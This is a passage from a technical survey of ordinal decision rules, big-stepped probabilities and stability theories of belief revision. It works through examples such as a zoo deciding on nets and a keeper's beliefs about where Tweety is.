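
Bet f pays more than g exactly when the bird flies, g pays more than h exactly when it sings, and f pays more than h only when it does both. Among the ten birds used earlier to show that the AND rule fails, six fly, six sing and two do both. By the lifting rule, f is better than g, g is better than h, and h is better than f. Condorcet found the same kind of cycle in majority voting, and here each state in effect counts as a vote weighted by its probability. Expected utility avoids the cycle because it depends on how much each bet pays, which averages £8 for f, £10 for g and £12 for h.

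To rule out such circles, Dubois and colleagues start from the axioms Leonard Savage used to justify expected utility. He showed that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy these axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. Dubois and colleagues keep the following axioms.

- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, it does not matter to the choice between them what that outcome is. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
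- The order of the outcomes is the same whatever event they depend on, unless the agent treats the event as impossible.
- If an agent would rather win a prize on one event than on another, this does not depend on the prize.
- Some outcomes are better than others. (Dubois and colleagues need three levels where Savage needed two.)

Dubois and colleagues then add the lifting rule. Savage also required the agent to rank all acts, with no cycles and no pairs left uncompared. Dubois and colleagues keep this requirement for strict preference but not for indifference.

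If birds normally fly, f is better than g, and if they normally sing, g is better than h. Strict preference is transitive, so f is better than h, which by the lifting rule means that birds normally do both. This inference is the AND rule, which Dubois and colleagues prove with bets arranged this way. The OR rule follows similarly. To obtain all of System P, they add an axiom from Daniel Lehmann, by which an act that is at least as good as another given A, and equally good given ¬A, is at least as good overall. Adding rational monotonicity as well leaves a single plausibility order of states, with ties allowed.

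System P describes the beliefs of an agent who compares acts state by state, without a common scale, and whose preferences never form a cycle. It can therefore be justified without appealing to defaults. The same argument rules out nearly all probability functions, because they violate the AND rule.

Fargier and Perny show that if a preference between two acts depends only on which does better in each state, it must come from a lifting rule, provided that the agent can order the outcomes and orders them the same way whatever event they depend on. Under these conditions, there is no better rule of this kind than lifting. *Qualitative decision theory* reaches the same conclusion and compares the limits of purely ordinal choice to well-known difficulties in voting theory.

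One drawback of the lifting rule is that indifference stops being transitive. Suppose a coin is equally likely to land either way. An agent who follows the rule is indifferent between winning £2 on heads and £1 on tails, and between winning £1 on tails and £1 on heads, but prefers £2 on heads to £1 on heads. The agent would also be indifferent between winning £1 on tails and £1,000,000 on heads.

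A more serious problem is that the agent is either reckless or undecided. Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with Savage's example of a cook who has broken five eggs into a bowl and doesn't know whether the sixth is fresh. The numbers rank the outcomes, with 6 as the best.

| Act | Egg is fresh | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 6 | 1 |
| Break it into a cup first | 5 | 3 |
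| Throw it away | 2 | 4 |

Under the lifting rule, the cook should break the egg into the bowl if it is more plausibly fresh, and throw it away if it is more plausibly rotten. If neither is more plausible, all three acts tie, so the cook never has a reason to prefer the cup, which most people would use when in doubt. A pessimist with no idea about the egg would choose the cup, since its worst outcome is 3 and the others' are 1 and 2. But a pessimist needs the common scale again once they have some opinion about the egg.

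For the same reason, a zoo that believes no animal will escape would refuse to buy the net even if it cost a penny and an escape would cost millions. Comparing acts only by their outcomes in the most plausible states leads to the same refusal. Fargier and Perny find this approach in Boutilier's *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* and in work by others. When the plausibility of some states can't be compared, the agent has the opposite problem and can rank very few acts. Dubois and colleagues call the result "rather negative" and leave open whether any other ordinal method could be both cautious and decisive.

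### When ranks are enough

The case for rankings is that many decisions do not need fine distinctions. The net is worth buying when the probability of escape is greater than the net's cost divided by the loss from an escape. At ε = 0.1, rank 1 covers probabilities from just above 0.01 to 0.1. If the loss is 100, a net that costs 1 or less is worth buying at all of these probabilities, and a net that costs more than 10 is worth buying at none of them. The zoo needs more than the rank only if the price is in between.

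Sometimes a rough ranking is enough to choose an action, and more precise probabilities would not change the choice. In another of Pearl's examples, one robot complains that it is dark, and a second advises it to push the light switch up. When the first robot replies that the switch is already up, the second advises pushing it down. At first, a normal switch that is down is a more plausible explanation for the dark than an abnormal switch that is up. Once the switch is known to be up, only the abnormal switch remains possible. If the switch was equally likely to be up or down to begin with, every probability of abnormality between 0 and one half leads to the same two pieces of advice.

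When ranks give the wrong answer about the net, a single mistake also does little harm. Buying the net when the probability is 0.02, or going without it when the probability is 0.08, loses an average of 3, compared with a possible loss of 100. Someone who finds numbers hard to obtain may find this acceptable.

Giang and Shenoy argue that the numbers are often spurious. Seismologists cannot predict major earthquakes, so a homeowner's probabilities for thirteen intensities would come from opinion or thin data. A homeowner who considered only the worst case, however, would have to plan for intensity 12. They present ranks as a reasonable middle way. But someone who doubts a probability does not have to replace it with a rank. A zoo that can say only that the chance of escape is between 0.02 and 0.08 can calculate the expected loss at both ends. It will find that the decision depends on where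 in the range the chance lies, so asking a keeper about the fence could be worth doing. If the zoo instead applied Pearl's rule in units of £20, the result would be a firm recommendation to buy, with no sign that the answer is uncertain.

### Repeated choices and small risks

The argument from low stakes weakens when the same choice comes up many times. Suppose the zoo has fifty such enclosures and the animals escape independently.

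| Chance of each escape | Expected loss without nets | Cost of fifty nets | Chance of at least one escape | Rank of "at least one escape" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 250 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 400 | 250 | 0.98 | 1 |

The wrong policy now has an average loss of 150, more than the loss from an escape. The ranks don't reflect this, because "at least one escape" has the same rank as a single escape.

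Pearl's rule can lead to conflicting decisions about the parts and the whole. In units of £20, each net has a cost of 5, which has utility rank 0, and the risk has rank −1, so the zoo should buy each net when considering it separately. If the zoo considers all fifty nets as one purchase, the cost of 250 has utility rank −2. The risk still has rank −1, because the least surprising way to lose money is a single escape. The zoo should therefore reject the package, even though the rule favours buying each net in it. With expected utility the two decisions agree, because the cost and the risk both grow fiftyfold.

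This conflict arises because the zoo adds the costs in ordinary numbers before converting them to ranks. If it adds only ranks, the cost never grows either, so fifty nets count as no more expensive than one. For the same reason, the planning equation in *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs* usually fails to separate good actions from bad ones.

Small risks from different sources accumulate in the same way. In the machine with a hundred parts, each 98% reliable, the probability that at least one part fails is 0.87. If a failure costs 100 and a full inspection that prevents it costs 5, the inspection is clearly worth buying. But the failure has rank 1, the same rank as an escape with a probability of 0.02, and a precaution against the escape is not worth buying at that price.

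A defender of rankings could give "at least one escape" rank 0 from the start, since it is more likely than not. Each single escape would then also have rank 0, as with the tickets in a fair lottery. Under both Pearl's rule and the pessimistic one, the zoo would buy all fifty nets. If each animal's chance of escape is 0.02, the zoo would pay 250 to avoid an expected loss of 100.

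## Probability distributions that behave like rankings

The zoo needs probabilities to decide about fifty nets, but default reasoning and plain belief rely on the AND rule, which most probability functions violate. One way to have both probabilities and the rule is to use only ordinary probability distributions that obey it.

### Big-stepped probabilities

Suppose someone picks a bird at random from an aviary with the following proportions.

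| World | Probability | All less probable worlds together | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies and sings | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Only flies | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Only sings | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0 | 3 |

In some probability distributions, each world is more probable than all the less probable worlds combined. Paul Snow studied these distributions in *Diverse confidence levels in a probabilistic semantics for conditional logics* (1999) and called them "atomic bound systems". Salem Benferhat, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade call them big-stepped probabilities.

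Here, "if A then normally B" means that B is more likely than not given A. The AND rule failed under this reading for the ten birds used earlier, but it holds in the aviary, where birds normally fly (0.85), normally sing (0.7) and normally do both (0.6). It holds because each world in the aviary is more probable than all the less probable worlds combined. So, of two propositions that don't overlap, the more probable is always the one that contains the most probable world in their union. Ranks compare propositions in the same way, so a default holds in the probabilities exactly when it holds in the ranking in the last column. The six rules of System P therefore hold too.

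Benferhat, Dubois and Prade, in *From linear possibility distributions to a non-infinitesimal probabilistic semantics of conditional knowledge*, show that a default follows from others in System P exactly when it holds in every big-stepped probability distribution in which the others hold. Their account uses ordinary numbers and a threshold of one half, whereas Adams's account of defaults needed probabilities that approach 1.

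The order of the worlds alone determines all the defaults, so probabilities of 0.98, 0.015, 0.004 and 0.001 would give the same defaults. The numbers still matter for decisions. A £1 bet that pays £10 if the bird does not fly returns £1.50 on average with the first distribution and 5p with the second.

Few distributions have such steps. Suppose an agent believes whatever is more likely than not, and every world has a positive probability. *Ordinal and Probabilistic Representations of Acceptance* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 2004) shows that the agent's beliefs stay closed under logic, whatever it learns, only if the distribution is big-stepped, except that the two least probable worlds may tie. Any other tie can break closure. If three worlds have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the agent believes "the first or the third" and "the second or the third", each with probability 0.6. By the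 AND rule it must then believe in the third world, which is the least probable.

Without ties, the agent also has an opinion on everything. The most probable remaining world always has more than half the probability, so the agent believes it is the actual one. A ranking lets an agent suspend judgment because several worlds can share rank 0.

### Closure at higher thresholds

An agent can also suspend judgment by using a threshold above one half. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Tommaso Flaminio and colleagues determine when the resulting beliefs are closed under logical consequence, assuming that every world has a positive probability. The condition is that every world in the agent's least probable belief is more probable than that belief's whole complement.

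| Threshold | Least probable belief | Its least probable world | Its complement | Beliefs closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Flies and sings (0.6) | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 0.7 | Sings (0.7) | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.85 | Flies (0.85) | 0.25 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.9 | Flies or does not sing (0.9) | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.95 | Flies or sings (0.95) | 0.1 | 0.05 | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.7, the agent believes that the bird flies and that it sings, but not that it does both. At 0.85, it believes that the bird flies, along with whatever follows from this, and has no opinion on whether it sings. The least probable belief must meet the condition. "Flies" meets it at both thresholds, but at 0.7 it is not the least probable belief.

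To see why the condition is sufficient, let S be the agent's least probable belief. A proposition that leaves out a world of S is less probable than S, because it loses more probability than it could gain from the whole complement of S. The agent therefore doesn't believe any such proposition, and believes exactly what follows from S. The condition is also necessary. If some world in S were no more probable than the complement of S, the proposition that this world is not actual would be at least as probable as S, so the agent would believe it even though it does not follow from S.

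The condition becomes more demanding as S covers more worlds. If S covers n worlds and each is more probable than the complement, then p(S) is more than n × (1 − p(S)), which means that

p(S) > n / (n + 1).

An agent's strongest belief must have a probability above 2/3 if it covers two worlds, and above 0.9 if it covers nine. If it leaves ten yes-or-no questions completely open, it covers 1,024 worlds and must have a probability above 0.999.

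Flaminio and colleagues also show that some threshold below 1 gives closed beliefs that go beyond logical truths exactly when the distribution has at least one step, that is, when some world outweighs all the less probable worlds together and there is at least one less probable world. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, an agent with a threshold of 0.7 believes that one of the first two worlds is actual but has no opinion on which. The aviary has three steps, which produce the three closed belief sets in the table. These correspond to the belief sets that Spohn gets from a ranking when disbelief requires a rank above 0, 1 or 2.

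However, closure at a high threshold may not survive new information. Suppose the agent with a threshold of 0.85 learns that the bird is not one that flies without singing. Conditioning raises the probabilities of the other three worlds to 0.8, 0.133 and 0.067. The agent now believes that the bird sings (0.933) and that it either does both or neither (0.867). But it does not believe the conjunction, that the bird flies and sings, because its probability is 0.8. Steeper steps would prevent this. If each world were at least six times as probable as all the later ones together, the most probable remaining world would always pass the threshold, but the agent would again have an opinion on everything.

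### An update that changes as little as possible

Conditioning gives new information a probability of 1, which is more than an agent needs to believe it. Flaminio and colleagues propose that the agent change nothing if the information already meets the threshold for belief, and otherwise use Jeffrey's rule to raise its probability exactly to the threshold. Of all the distributions that give the information that probability, the result is the closest to the old distribution by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

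With a threshold of 0.85, two possible updates in the aviary are as follows.

| World | Before | After learning "does not fly" | After learning "sings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies and sings | 0.6 | 0.106 | 0.729 |
| Only flies | 0.25 | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| Only sings | 0.1 | 0.567 | 0.121 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.283 | 0.025 |

In the first update, the agent stops believing that the bird flies and comes to believe that it does not. Both worlds in which the bird does not fly are more probable than the remaining 0.15, so the agent's beliefs are still closed. In the second update, the agent learns something compatible with its beliefs, but afterward its beliefs are not closed. The agent believes that the bird sings (0.85) and that it flies (0.854), but not that it does both (0.729).

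The difference depends on how evenly the probability is spread within the new information. If the agent did not already believe the information, the new beliefs are closed when the least probable world in it has more than (1 − λ)/λ of the information's probability, where λ is the threshold. For λ = 0.85, this fraction is about 0.18. The least probable world in "does not fly" is above it, with a third of the probability, while the least probable world in "sings" is below it, with a seventh.

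The method always satisfies the AGM postulates of Success, Inclusion and Congruence, but it can violate Closure, Preservation and Consistency. Confirming evidence also has no effect, so if the agent already believes from one report that the bird sings, a second independent report changes nothing. The method therefore suits a final verdict that something is at least 85% likely, but not separate pieces of evidence that should add up.

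### Adding likelihoods and neglecting small ones

Dubois and Fargier (2004), in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*, approach the same territory without starting from numbers. They study orders of propositions by likelihood and consider two properties:

- **Additivity.** Removing the worlds that two propositions share does not change which is more likely. This is de Finetti's axiom.
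- **Negligibility.** If A, B and C do not overlap, and A is more likely than B and more likely than C, then A is more likely than "B or C".

Probabilities are additive but usually violate negligibility, while rankings satisfy negligibility but usually violate additivity. In the aviary, "flies" and "flies and sings" both have rank 0, although "flies" includes an extra world. Additivity requires "flies" to be more likely, because removing the world they share leaves one world in "flies" and none in "flies and sings".

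Dubois and Fargier prove that if an order is transitive, compares every two propositions and has both properties, then only the three least likely possible worlds can tie. They find two ways to avoid this restriction, each of which weakens one of the requirements.

One way is to remove the worlds that A and B share before comparing ranks. A is then more likely than B if the most normal world in A but not B is more normal than every world in B but not A. The resulting order is additive, but equal likelihood is no longer transitive. If worlds a and b tie and c is less normal, then "a or c" ties with b, and b ties with a, but "a or c" is more likely than a. The lifting rule for decisions without a common scale has the same defect.

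The other way is to use a wider class of big-stepped probabilities, such as 0.4, 0.4, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04, in which worlds may tie as long as each one outweighs all the strictly less probable worlds together. One can then compare two propositions by counting their worlds at the highest probability level, then at the next level if the counts are equal, and so on. Dubois and Fargier also allow unequal probabilities within a level, provided that each world still outweighs all the lower levels together.

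| | Additive | Much less likely possibilities are negligible | Equal likelihood is transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in general | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks after removing shared worlds | Yes | Yes, if the propositions do not overlap | No |
| Wider big-stepped probabilities | Yes | Only between levels | Yes |

In the wider class, the AND rule can fail at a threshold of one half. In the example with five worlds, "the first, third or fifth" and "the second, third or fifth" each have probability 0.52, but their conjunction has only 0.12. At a threshold of 0.8, the beliefs are closed, and the agent believes that one of the first two worlds is actual. The wider class therefore allows suspended judgment, but the threshold has to fall at one of the steps.

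### The choice of worlds

In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets, all the worlds are equally probable, so there are no steps between them. A belief threshold of 0.99 or less produces the contradiction in the lottery paradox, and a higher threshold lets the agent believe only logical truths. If the tickets' chances differ slightly, the agent may be able to believe that the least likely ticket will lose, but can't believe anything about the others.

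The steps also depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. Suppose that half the birds of each kind in the aviary wear a ring on the left leg and the other half on the right. The four worlds become eight, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.125, 0.125, 0.05, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.025. This removes every step, because the less probable worlds now total 0.4 for a world of 0.3, 0.15 for a world of 0.125, and 0.05 for a world of 0.05. No threshold below 1 now gives closed beliefs beyond logical truths, even though the rings have nothing to do with flying or singing.

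With a threshold of 0.85, for example, the agent believes that the bird is not a left-ringed bird that only flies, and that it is not a right-ringed bird that only flies, because each claim has a probability of 0.875. But the agent doesn't believe that the bird is not one that only flies, because that claim has a probability of 0.75. A ranking avoids this problem because when a world is divided in two, both halves can keep the original world's rank.

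Dubois and colleagues accept that big-stepped probabilities need a "suitable partition" and suggest finding one by taking the smallest set of worlds that is more probable than its complement, setting it aside, and repeating the procedure with the remaining worlds. With the eight worlds, this first pairs the two worlds of 0.3, then the two of 0.125, and so on, which restores the original four. In the fair lottery, any 51 tickets could form the first set, so one agent could conclude that the winner is among tickets 1 to 51 and another that it is among tickets 50 to 100.

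Their answer to the lottery paradox is that nobody should reason by default about lotteries, because no outcome is typical. Default rules belong to domains with a normal course of events, where planes usually do not crash and houses usually do not collapse. They conjecture that in such domains, some partition that makes sense to the agent will have big steps.

This is a good answer for lotteries, but a distribution can lack steps even when there is a normal course of events. In a machine with a hundred independent parts, each part normally works, with a probability of 0.98. Every additional failure makes a world 49 times less probable. But for any number of failures from 1 to 99, there are at least a hundred worlds with that many, so together they are more probable than any single world with one fewer failure. The only step is between 99 failures and 100, so the agent's only closed belief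 beyond logical truths would be that at least one part will work.

If the agent uses a coarser division, distinguishing only between "at most three parts fail" and "more than three fail", the first has a probability of 0.86, so the agent can believe it. But the agent then has no beliefs about particular parts, and a mechanic would need those beliefs.

Some realistic models have a large step. In the part of the ALARM network that Druzdzel examined, the most probable combination of values has probability 0.52, more than all the others together. This is enough for closed beliefs at a threshold of 0.52, but it does not show whether there are further steps among the less probable combinations. An agent would need those steps after learning that the most probable combination is not the actual one.

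*A big-stepped probability approach for discovering default rules* instead extracts default rules from a database of examples. Someone who later adds a distinction, even one as irrelevant as the rings, must recheck whether those rules' conclusions can still be joined.

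## Reading beliefs off probabilities and keeping the two in step

Few distributions have big steps, so another approach is to allow any distribution and change the rule that turns probabilities into beliefs. A good rule should give a logically closed belief set, and the beliefs should still match the probabilities after the agent learns something.

### The stability rule

In 2013 the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed that an agent's strongest belief should have a probability that stays high whatever compatible evidence comes in. A proposition S is stable for a threshold t, which is at least one half, if

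p(S ∣ E) > t, for every E that is compatible with S and has positive probability.

The agent believes the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it, so the belief set is consistent and closed.

Suppose Tweety's enclosure is empty. The keeper assigns probability 0.48 to Tweety being at the vet, 0.32 to his being in quarantine and 0.20 to his having escaped, and uses a threshold of one half for belief.

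| Proposition | Probability | Lowest probability after compatible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vet | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Vet or quarantine | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Vet or escaped | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Quarantine or escaped | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Only "vet or quarantine" keeps a probability above one half, so the keeper believes that the staff moved Tweety but has no opinion on where. "Vet or escaped" is also more likely than not, but its probability would fall to 0.38 if the keeper learned that Tweety was not at the vet.

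The most damaging evidence against S leaves only the least probable world in S and all the worlds outside it. If every world has a positive probability, S is therefore stable exactly when every world w in S satisfies

p(w) > t/(1 − t) × p(¬S).

At a threshold of one half, threshold beliefs are closed only if the least probable belief meets this same condition. The stability rule requires a proposition that meets the condition, and one always exists because the set of all worlds meets it.

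### From stable propositions to ranks

Of any two stable propositions, one contains the other. Suppose instead that a stable proposition S had a world s outside another stable proposition T, and T had a world r outside S. Because S is stable, s would be more probable than everything outside S, including r. But T is also stable, so r would be more probable than s, which is a contradiction.

The stable propositions are therefore nested, which gives a ranking. The worlds in the smallest stable proposition get rank 0, those that the next one adds get rank 1, and so on. For the keeper, "vet" and "quarantine" have rank 0 and "escaped" has rank 1. At a threshold of one half, these ranks match those from Giang and Shenoy's conversion.

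Raidl and Skovgaard-Olsen (2017), in *Bridging Ranking Theory and the Stability Theory of Belief*, compare Leitgeb's and Spohn's theories as solutions to the lottery paradox. They translate between ranking functions and probability functions, and find that models of Leitgeb's theory correspond to certain models of Spohn's, but not the reverse. Ranking theory is therefore more permissive. For example, it allows one to believe that all hundred parts of the machine will hold, although the probability of this is only 0.13, which is too low for the belief to be stable in Leitgeb's sense.

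Raidl and Skovgaard-Olsen also use the translation to develop a new probabilistic notion of belief, and they ask whether stability is really a property of belief. With a ranking, stability doesn't have to be required separately, because evidence compatible with the agent's strongest belief leaves at least one world at rank 0, so the agent keeps that belief.

### Two routes to a new belief

An agent with both probabilities and beliefs can respond to new evidence by revising its beliefs directly, or by conditioning its probabilities and then reading new beliefs off them. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, say that a method of revising beliefs tracks conditioning if both routes lead to the same beliefs for any distribution and any evidence with positive probability. An agent with such a method could reason with propositions alone.

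The ranking that comes from stable propositions can be used to revise beliefs directly. After learning E, the agent believes that one of the lowest-ranked worlds in E is actual. This method satisfies the AGM postulates, but the resulting beliefs do not always match those read off the probabilities after conditioning on E. Suppose a colleague tells the keeper that the staff did move Tweety.

| | Vet | Quarantine | Escaped |
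|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Rank before | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability after | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rank after conditioning the old ranks | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| Rank from the new probabilities | 0 | 1 | ∞ |

The direct route changes nothing, because the keeper already believed the news. On the other route, "vet" is now more probable than all the other possibilities combined, so the keeper comes to believe that Tweety is at the vet. This violates the AGM postulate of Inclusion, because the new belief does not follow from the old beliefs and the news.

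The change of mind is understandable, because the keeper had believed with a probability of only 0.8 that the staff had moved Tweety, and the report removed the remaining doubt. "Vet" was always one and a half times as probable as "quarantine", but the chance of escape had kept the probability of "vet" below one half. AGM revision cannot represent this change, because in AGM, confirming something the agent already believes leaves the agent's beliefs as they were.

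### Why AGM revision cannot track conditioning

Lin and Kelly prove that no sensible rule for reading beliefs off probabilities lets AGM revision track conditioning when a question has three or more possible answers. They call a rule sensible if it meets four conditions:

- **Not too sceptical.** For each answer, there is a region of distributions throughout which the agent accepts it. A single point or a line doesn't count as a region.
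- **Not too opinionated.** In some such region, the agent accepts only that one of several answers is true.
- **Consistent.** The agent never accepts a contradiction.
- **Monotone towards certainty.** If the agent accepts an answer, it still accepts it when the distribution moves in a straight line towards certainty in that answer.

The first two conditions are essential because AGM and tracking together still allow an agent to believe only what has probability 1, which is too sceptical, or always to believe that the most probable world is the actual one, which is too opinionated. Under the second rule, an agent would believe that a particular lottery ticket will win merely because its chance is slightly better than the others'.

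One of Lin and Kelly's examples, with numbers added, shows the conflict. At most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford, and Nogot has shown the agent car keys and a driving licence. The probability that Nogot owns a Ford is 0.60, that Havit does is 0.21, and that nobody does is 0.19. When only two answers remain, suppose the agent accepts one if it is more than three times as probable as the other, and otherwise suspends judgment. If the agent's revisions track conditioning and satisfy AGM, the following steps lead to a contradiction:

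1. If the agent learned that Havit has no Ford, it would accept "Nogot" over "nobody", because 0.60 is more than three times 0.19. If it learned that Havit has one, it would also reject "nobody". By Inclusion, it must therefore reject "nobody" already.
2. If it learned that one of the friends has a Ford, it would suspend judgment between them, because 0.60 is less than three times 0.21. By Preservation, it therefore cannot already believe that the owner is Nogot, or that it is Havit. Its strongest belief is that one of them has a Ford.
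3. If it learned that Nogot has no Ford, Preservation would require it to keep this belief and conclude that Havit has one. But "Havit" is barely more probable than "nobody", so it should suspend judgment.

Lin and Kelly blame Preservation. The agent believed that somebody had a Ford mainly because of the evidence about Nogot, so it is reasonable to drop this belief when that evidence turns out to be misleading.

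Leitgeb's later theory, the "Humean thesis", keeps AGM by relaxing the link between probability and belief. The agent's strongest belief must be stable but need not be the strongest stable proposition. After hearing that the staff moved Tweety, the keeper may therefore continue to believe only "vet or quarantine". Krzysztof Mierzewski, in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, points out that this requires a second probability threshold, above which the agent believes every proposition, and that this threshold may have to change.

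In the keeper's case, the threshold for belief must at first be above 0.68, so that the keeper does not believe "vet or escaped", and no higher than 0.80. If the keeper learns that Tweety is not at the vet, AGM revision leads to the belief that Tweety is in quarantine. The probability of this is 0.62, so the threshold has to drop to 0.62 or lower. Lowering it is hard to justify except as a way to satisfy AGM.

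In 2022, Mierzewski published another way to reconcile the two, starting from the beliefs. The agent uses the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that would produce a given plausibility order under the stability rule. Conditioning that distribution always leads to AGM revision. The keeper's distribution would make "vet" and "quarantine" equally probable, so hearing that the staff had moved Tweety would not favour either. But this shows only that an AGM agent can be described as a Bayesian with very even probabilities, which does not help a keeper who thinks the vet is the likelier place.

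### A rule based on odds

Lin and Kelly give up Preservation and combine Isaac Levi's acceptance rule with Yoav Shoham's revision method. The agent rules out every world that is less than 1/q times as probable as the most probable world, where q is a fixed number of at least 1, and believes that the actual world is among those that remain.

With q = 3, the agent in the Ford example rules out "nobody" and believes that one of the friends has a Ford. If it then learns that Nogot has none, "Havit" and "nobody" are both within the limit, so it suspends judgment. By contrast, the stability rule with a threshold of 0.75 would not let the agent believe that somebody has a Ford, because the probability of this, initially 0.81, would fall to 0.525 if Nogot turned out to have none. The stability rule satisfies Preservation by excluding beliefs that compatible evidence could overturn.

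The odds rule also orders the worlds, with one world more plausible than another if it is more than q times as probable. Conditioning does not change the odds between worlds that remain possible, so it does not change their order. To revise its beliefs, the agent only has to discard the worlds that the evidence excludes and find the remaining worlds with none more plausible. This always gives the same result as conditioning first and then applying the odds rule.

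The order is only partial, however. In the Ford example, "Nogot" is above "nobody", but "Havit" is not comparable with either. The agent's reasoning therefore violates rational monotonicity, the rule that a normal conclusion survives any further information that is not normally false. Mierzewski reports that Lin and Kelly proved that a default follows from a finite list of defaults under the odds rule exactly when it follows in System P. Unlike Adams's account and big-stepped probabilities, the odds rule works with any single distribution.

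### The logic of stable beliefs

One can also keep the stability rule and give up AGM by letting the agent condition its probabilities and reapply the rule each time it learns something. This method tracks conditioning by definition, but as Lin and Kelly note, any rule can do so if the agent may consult the probabilities at every step. Mierzewski takes on the harder task of describing the resulting revisions in terms of beliefs alone.

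Stable revision satisfies Preservation and rational monotonicity. Suppose the agent's strongest belief after learning A is S, and B is compatible with S. After the agent also learns B, the part of S inside B is still stable, because any evidence that could lower its probability would have lowered the probability of S before. The new strongest belief is therefore at least as strong as this part of S, so the agent keeps all its earlier beliefs.

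The keeper's case instead violates the OR rule, even in the weaker form that holds for fixed thresholds. On learning that the staff moved Tweety, the keeper would conclude that Tweety is at the vet, and so not in quarantine. On learning that they did not, the keeper would also conclude that Tweety is not in quarantine. The staff either moved Tweety or did not, yet the keeper does not now believe that Tweety is not in quarantine. Mierzewski proves that such cases exist at every threshold below 1 if there are at least three worlds.

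One defence is that supposing the staff moved Tweety is different from being told so, and the keeper has not been told anything yet. But the keeper's beliefs still look odd on either reading, because the keeper does not rule out quarantine when its probability is 0.32 but does rule it out after the report has raised that probability to 0.40.

Mierzewski identifies a restriction under which reasoning by cases still works. Suppose the agent would draw the same conclusion from A as from B. It may draw that conclusion from "A or B" if every A-world it would rule out on learning A is also a B-world, and every B-world it would rule out on learning B is also an A-world.

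In Mierzewski's example, an animal is a sparrow (40%), a turtle (20%), a pit viper (20%), a king cobra (16%) or a platypus (4%). If the agent learns that the animal lays eggs, which excludes the viper, it rules out only the platypus from the remaining animals. The same happens if it learns instead that the animal is venomous. Since a platypus both lays eggs and is venomous, the agent can also conclude from "it lays eggs or is venomous" that the animal is not a platypus.

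### Belief revision without an order of worlds

No plausibility order can represent stable revision. In the keeper's case, "vet" and "quarantine" would both have to be among the most normal worlds, because the keeper believes neither of them alone. Learning that one of the two is true rules out only "escaped". Both would therefore still be most normal, and the keeper would learn nothing about where Tweety is. The same argument applies to partial orders and to ranking functions. The stability rule gives a ranking at each moment, but the agent must compute a new one from the probabilities after each piece of evidence.

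Mierzewski therefore uses a selection function σ, which maps each proposition E to the strongest proposition σ(E) that the agent would believe after learning E. Five conditions are necessary and sufficient for the stability rule, at a threshold of one half, to generate a given selection function from some distribution that gives every world a positive probability.

1. σ(E) is empty only if E is.
2. σ(E) is always a part of E.
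3. If σ(A) is compatible with B, then σ(A ∩ B) is a part of σ(A) ∩ B.
4. If σ(A ∪ X) = X for each X on a finite list, and U is the union of the propositions on the list, then σ(A ∪ U) is a part of U.
5. The comparisons between worlds and propositions that σ implies are balanced, in a sense explained below.

If the agent would believe w on learning "w or X", where X does not include w, then w must be more probable than X. Otherwise, w is at most as probable as X. Suppose two lists of propositions have the same length, and each world occurs as often in one list as in the other. The probabilities in the two lists then have the same total. If the comparisons make each proposition in the first list at least as probable as its partner in the second, none can be more probable than its partner. The fifth condition requires the comparisons to also make each proposition in the second list at least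 as probable as its partner.

Suppose an agent would believe d on learning "d, b or c", would not believe a on learning "a, b or c", and would not believe d on learning "a or d". The first requires d to be more probable than "b or c", the second requires "b or c" to be at least as probable as a, and the third requires a to be at least as probable as d. No distribution satisfies all three, and the fifth condition rules the pattern out. That condition is a variant of one that Dana Scott used in 1964 to determine when comparisons of likelihood can come from a probability function. A second theorem by Mierzewski covers every threshold that is a fraction.

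These conditions mention only beliefs, so the theorem describes stable revision without probabilities. But the fifth condition reconstructs the arithmetic of probability in another form, and Mierzewski accepts that the result is much less qualitative than usual theories of belief revision. The pattern of beliefs can even reflect the threshold. For example, four worlds might have probabilities in the ratio 4:3:2:2. With a threshold of one half, an agent that learns that one of two worlds is actual would believe the first over the second, and the second over the third or fourth. But if it learned that the actual world was the first, third or fourth, it would not believe that it was the first, because 4 is not more than 2 + 2.

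No distribution produces these four answers at a threshold of two thirds, where a world has to be more than twice as probable as its rivals together. The first world would have to be more than twice as probable as the second, and the second more than twice as probable as each of the other two. The first would then be more than four times as probable as each of those two, and so more than twice as probable as both together. The agent would therefore believe the first world on learning "the first, third or fourth", which contradicts one of the four answers.

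Hild and Spohn showed that ranks also contain hidden numbers, so hidden numbers alone are not a reason to prefer ranks to stable revision. In practice, the two differ in how much an agent has to remember. Mierzewski shows that, with n worlds, a plan for stable revision depends on n × (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) comparisons of one world with a set of others. For 20 worlds, this is more than ten million comparisons, whereas an order of worlds requires only 190 comparisons between pairs. An agent who wants to revise by the stability rule would do better to remember the 20 probabilities.

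### Many worlds and finer distinctions

The more worlds a stable belief leaves open, the higher its probability must be, as with closed threshold beliefs. Raising the stability threshold raises the required probability further. At a threshold of 0.9, a belief that leaves ten worlds open must have a probability above 0.989. In the machine example, the strongest stable belief is again only that at least one part will work.

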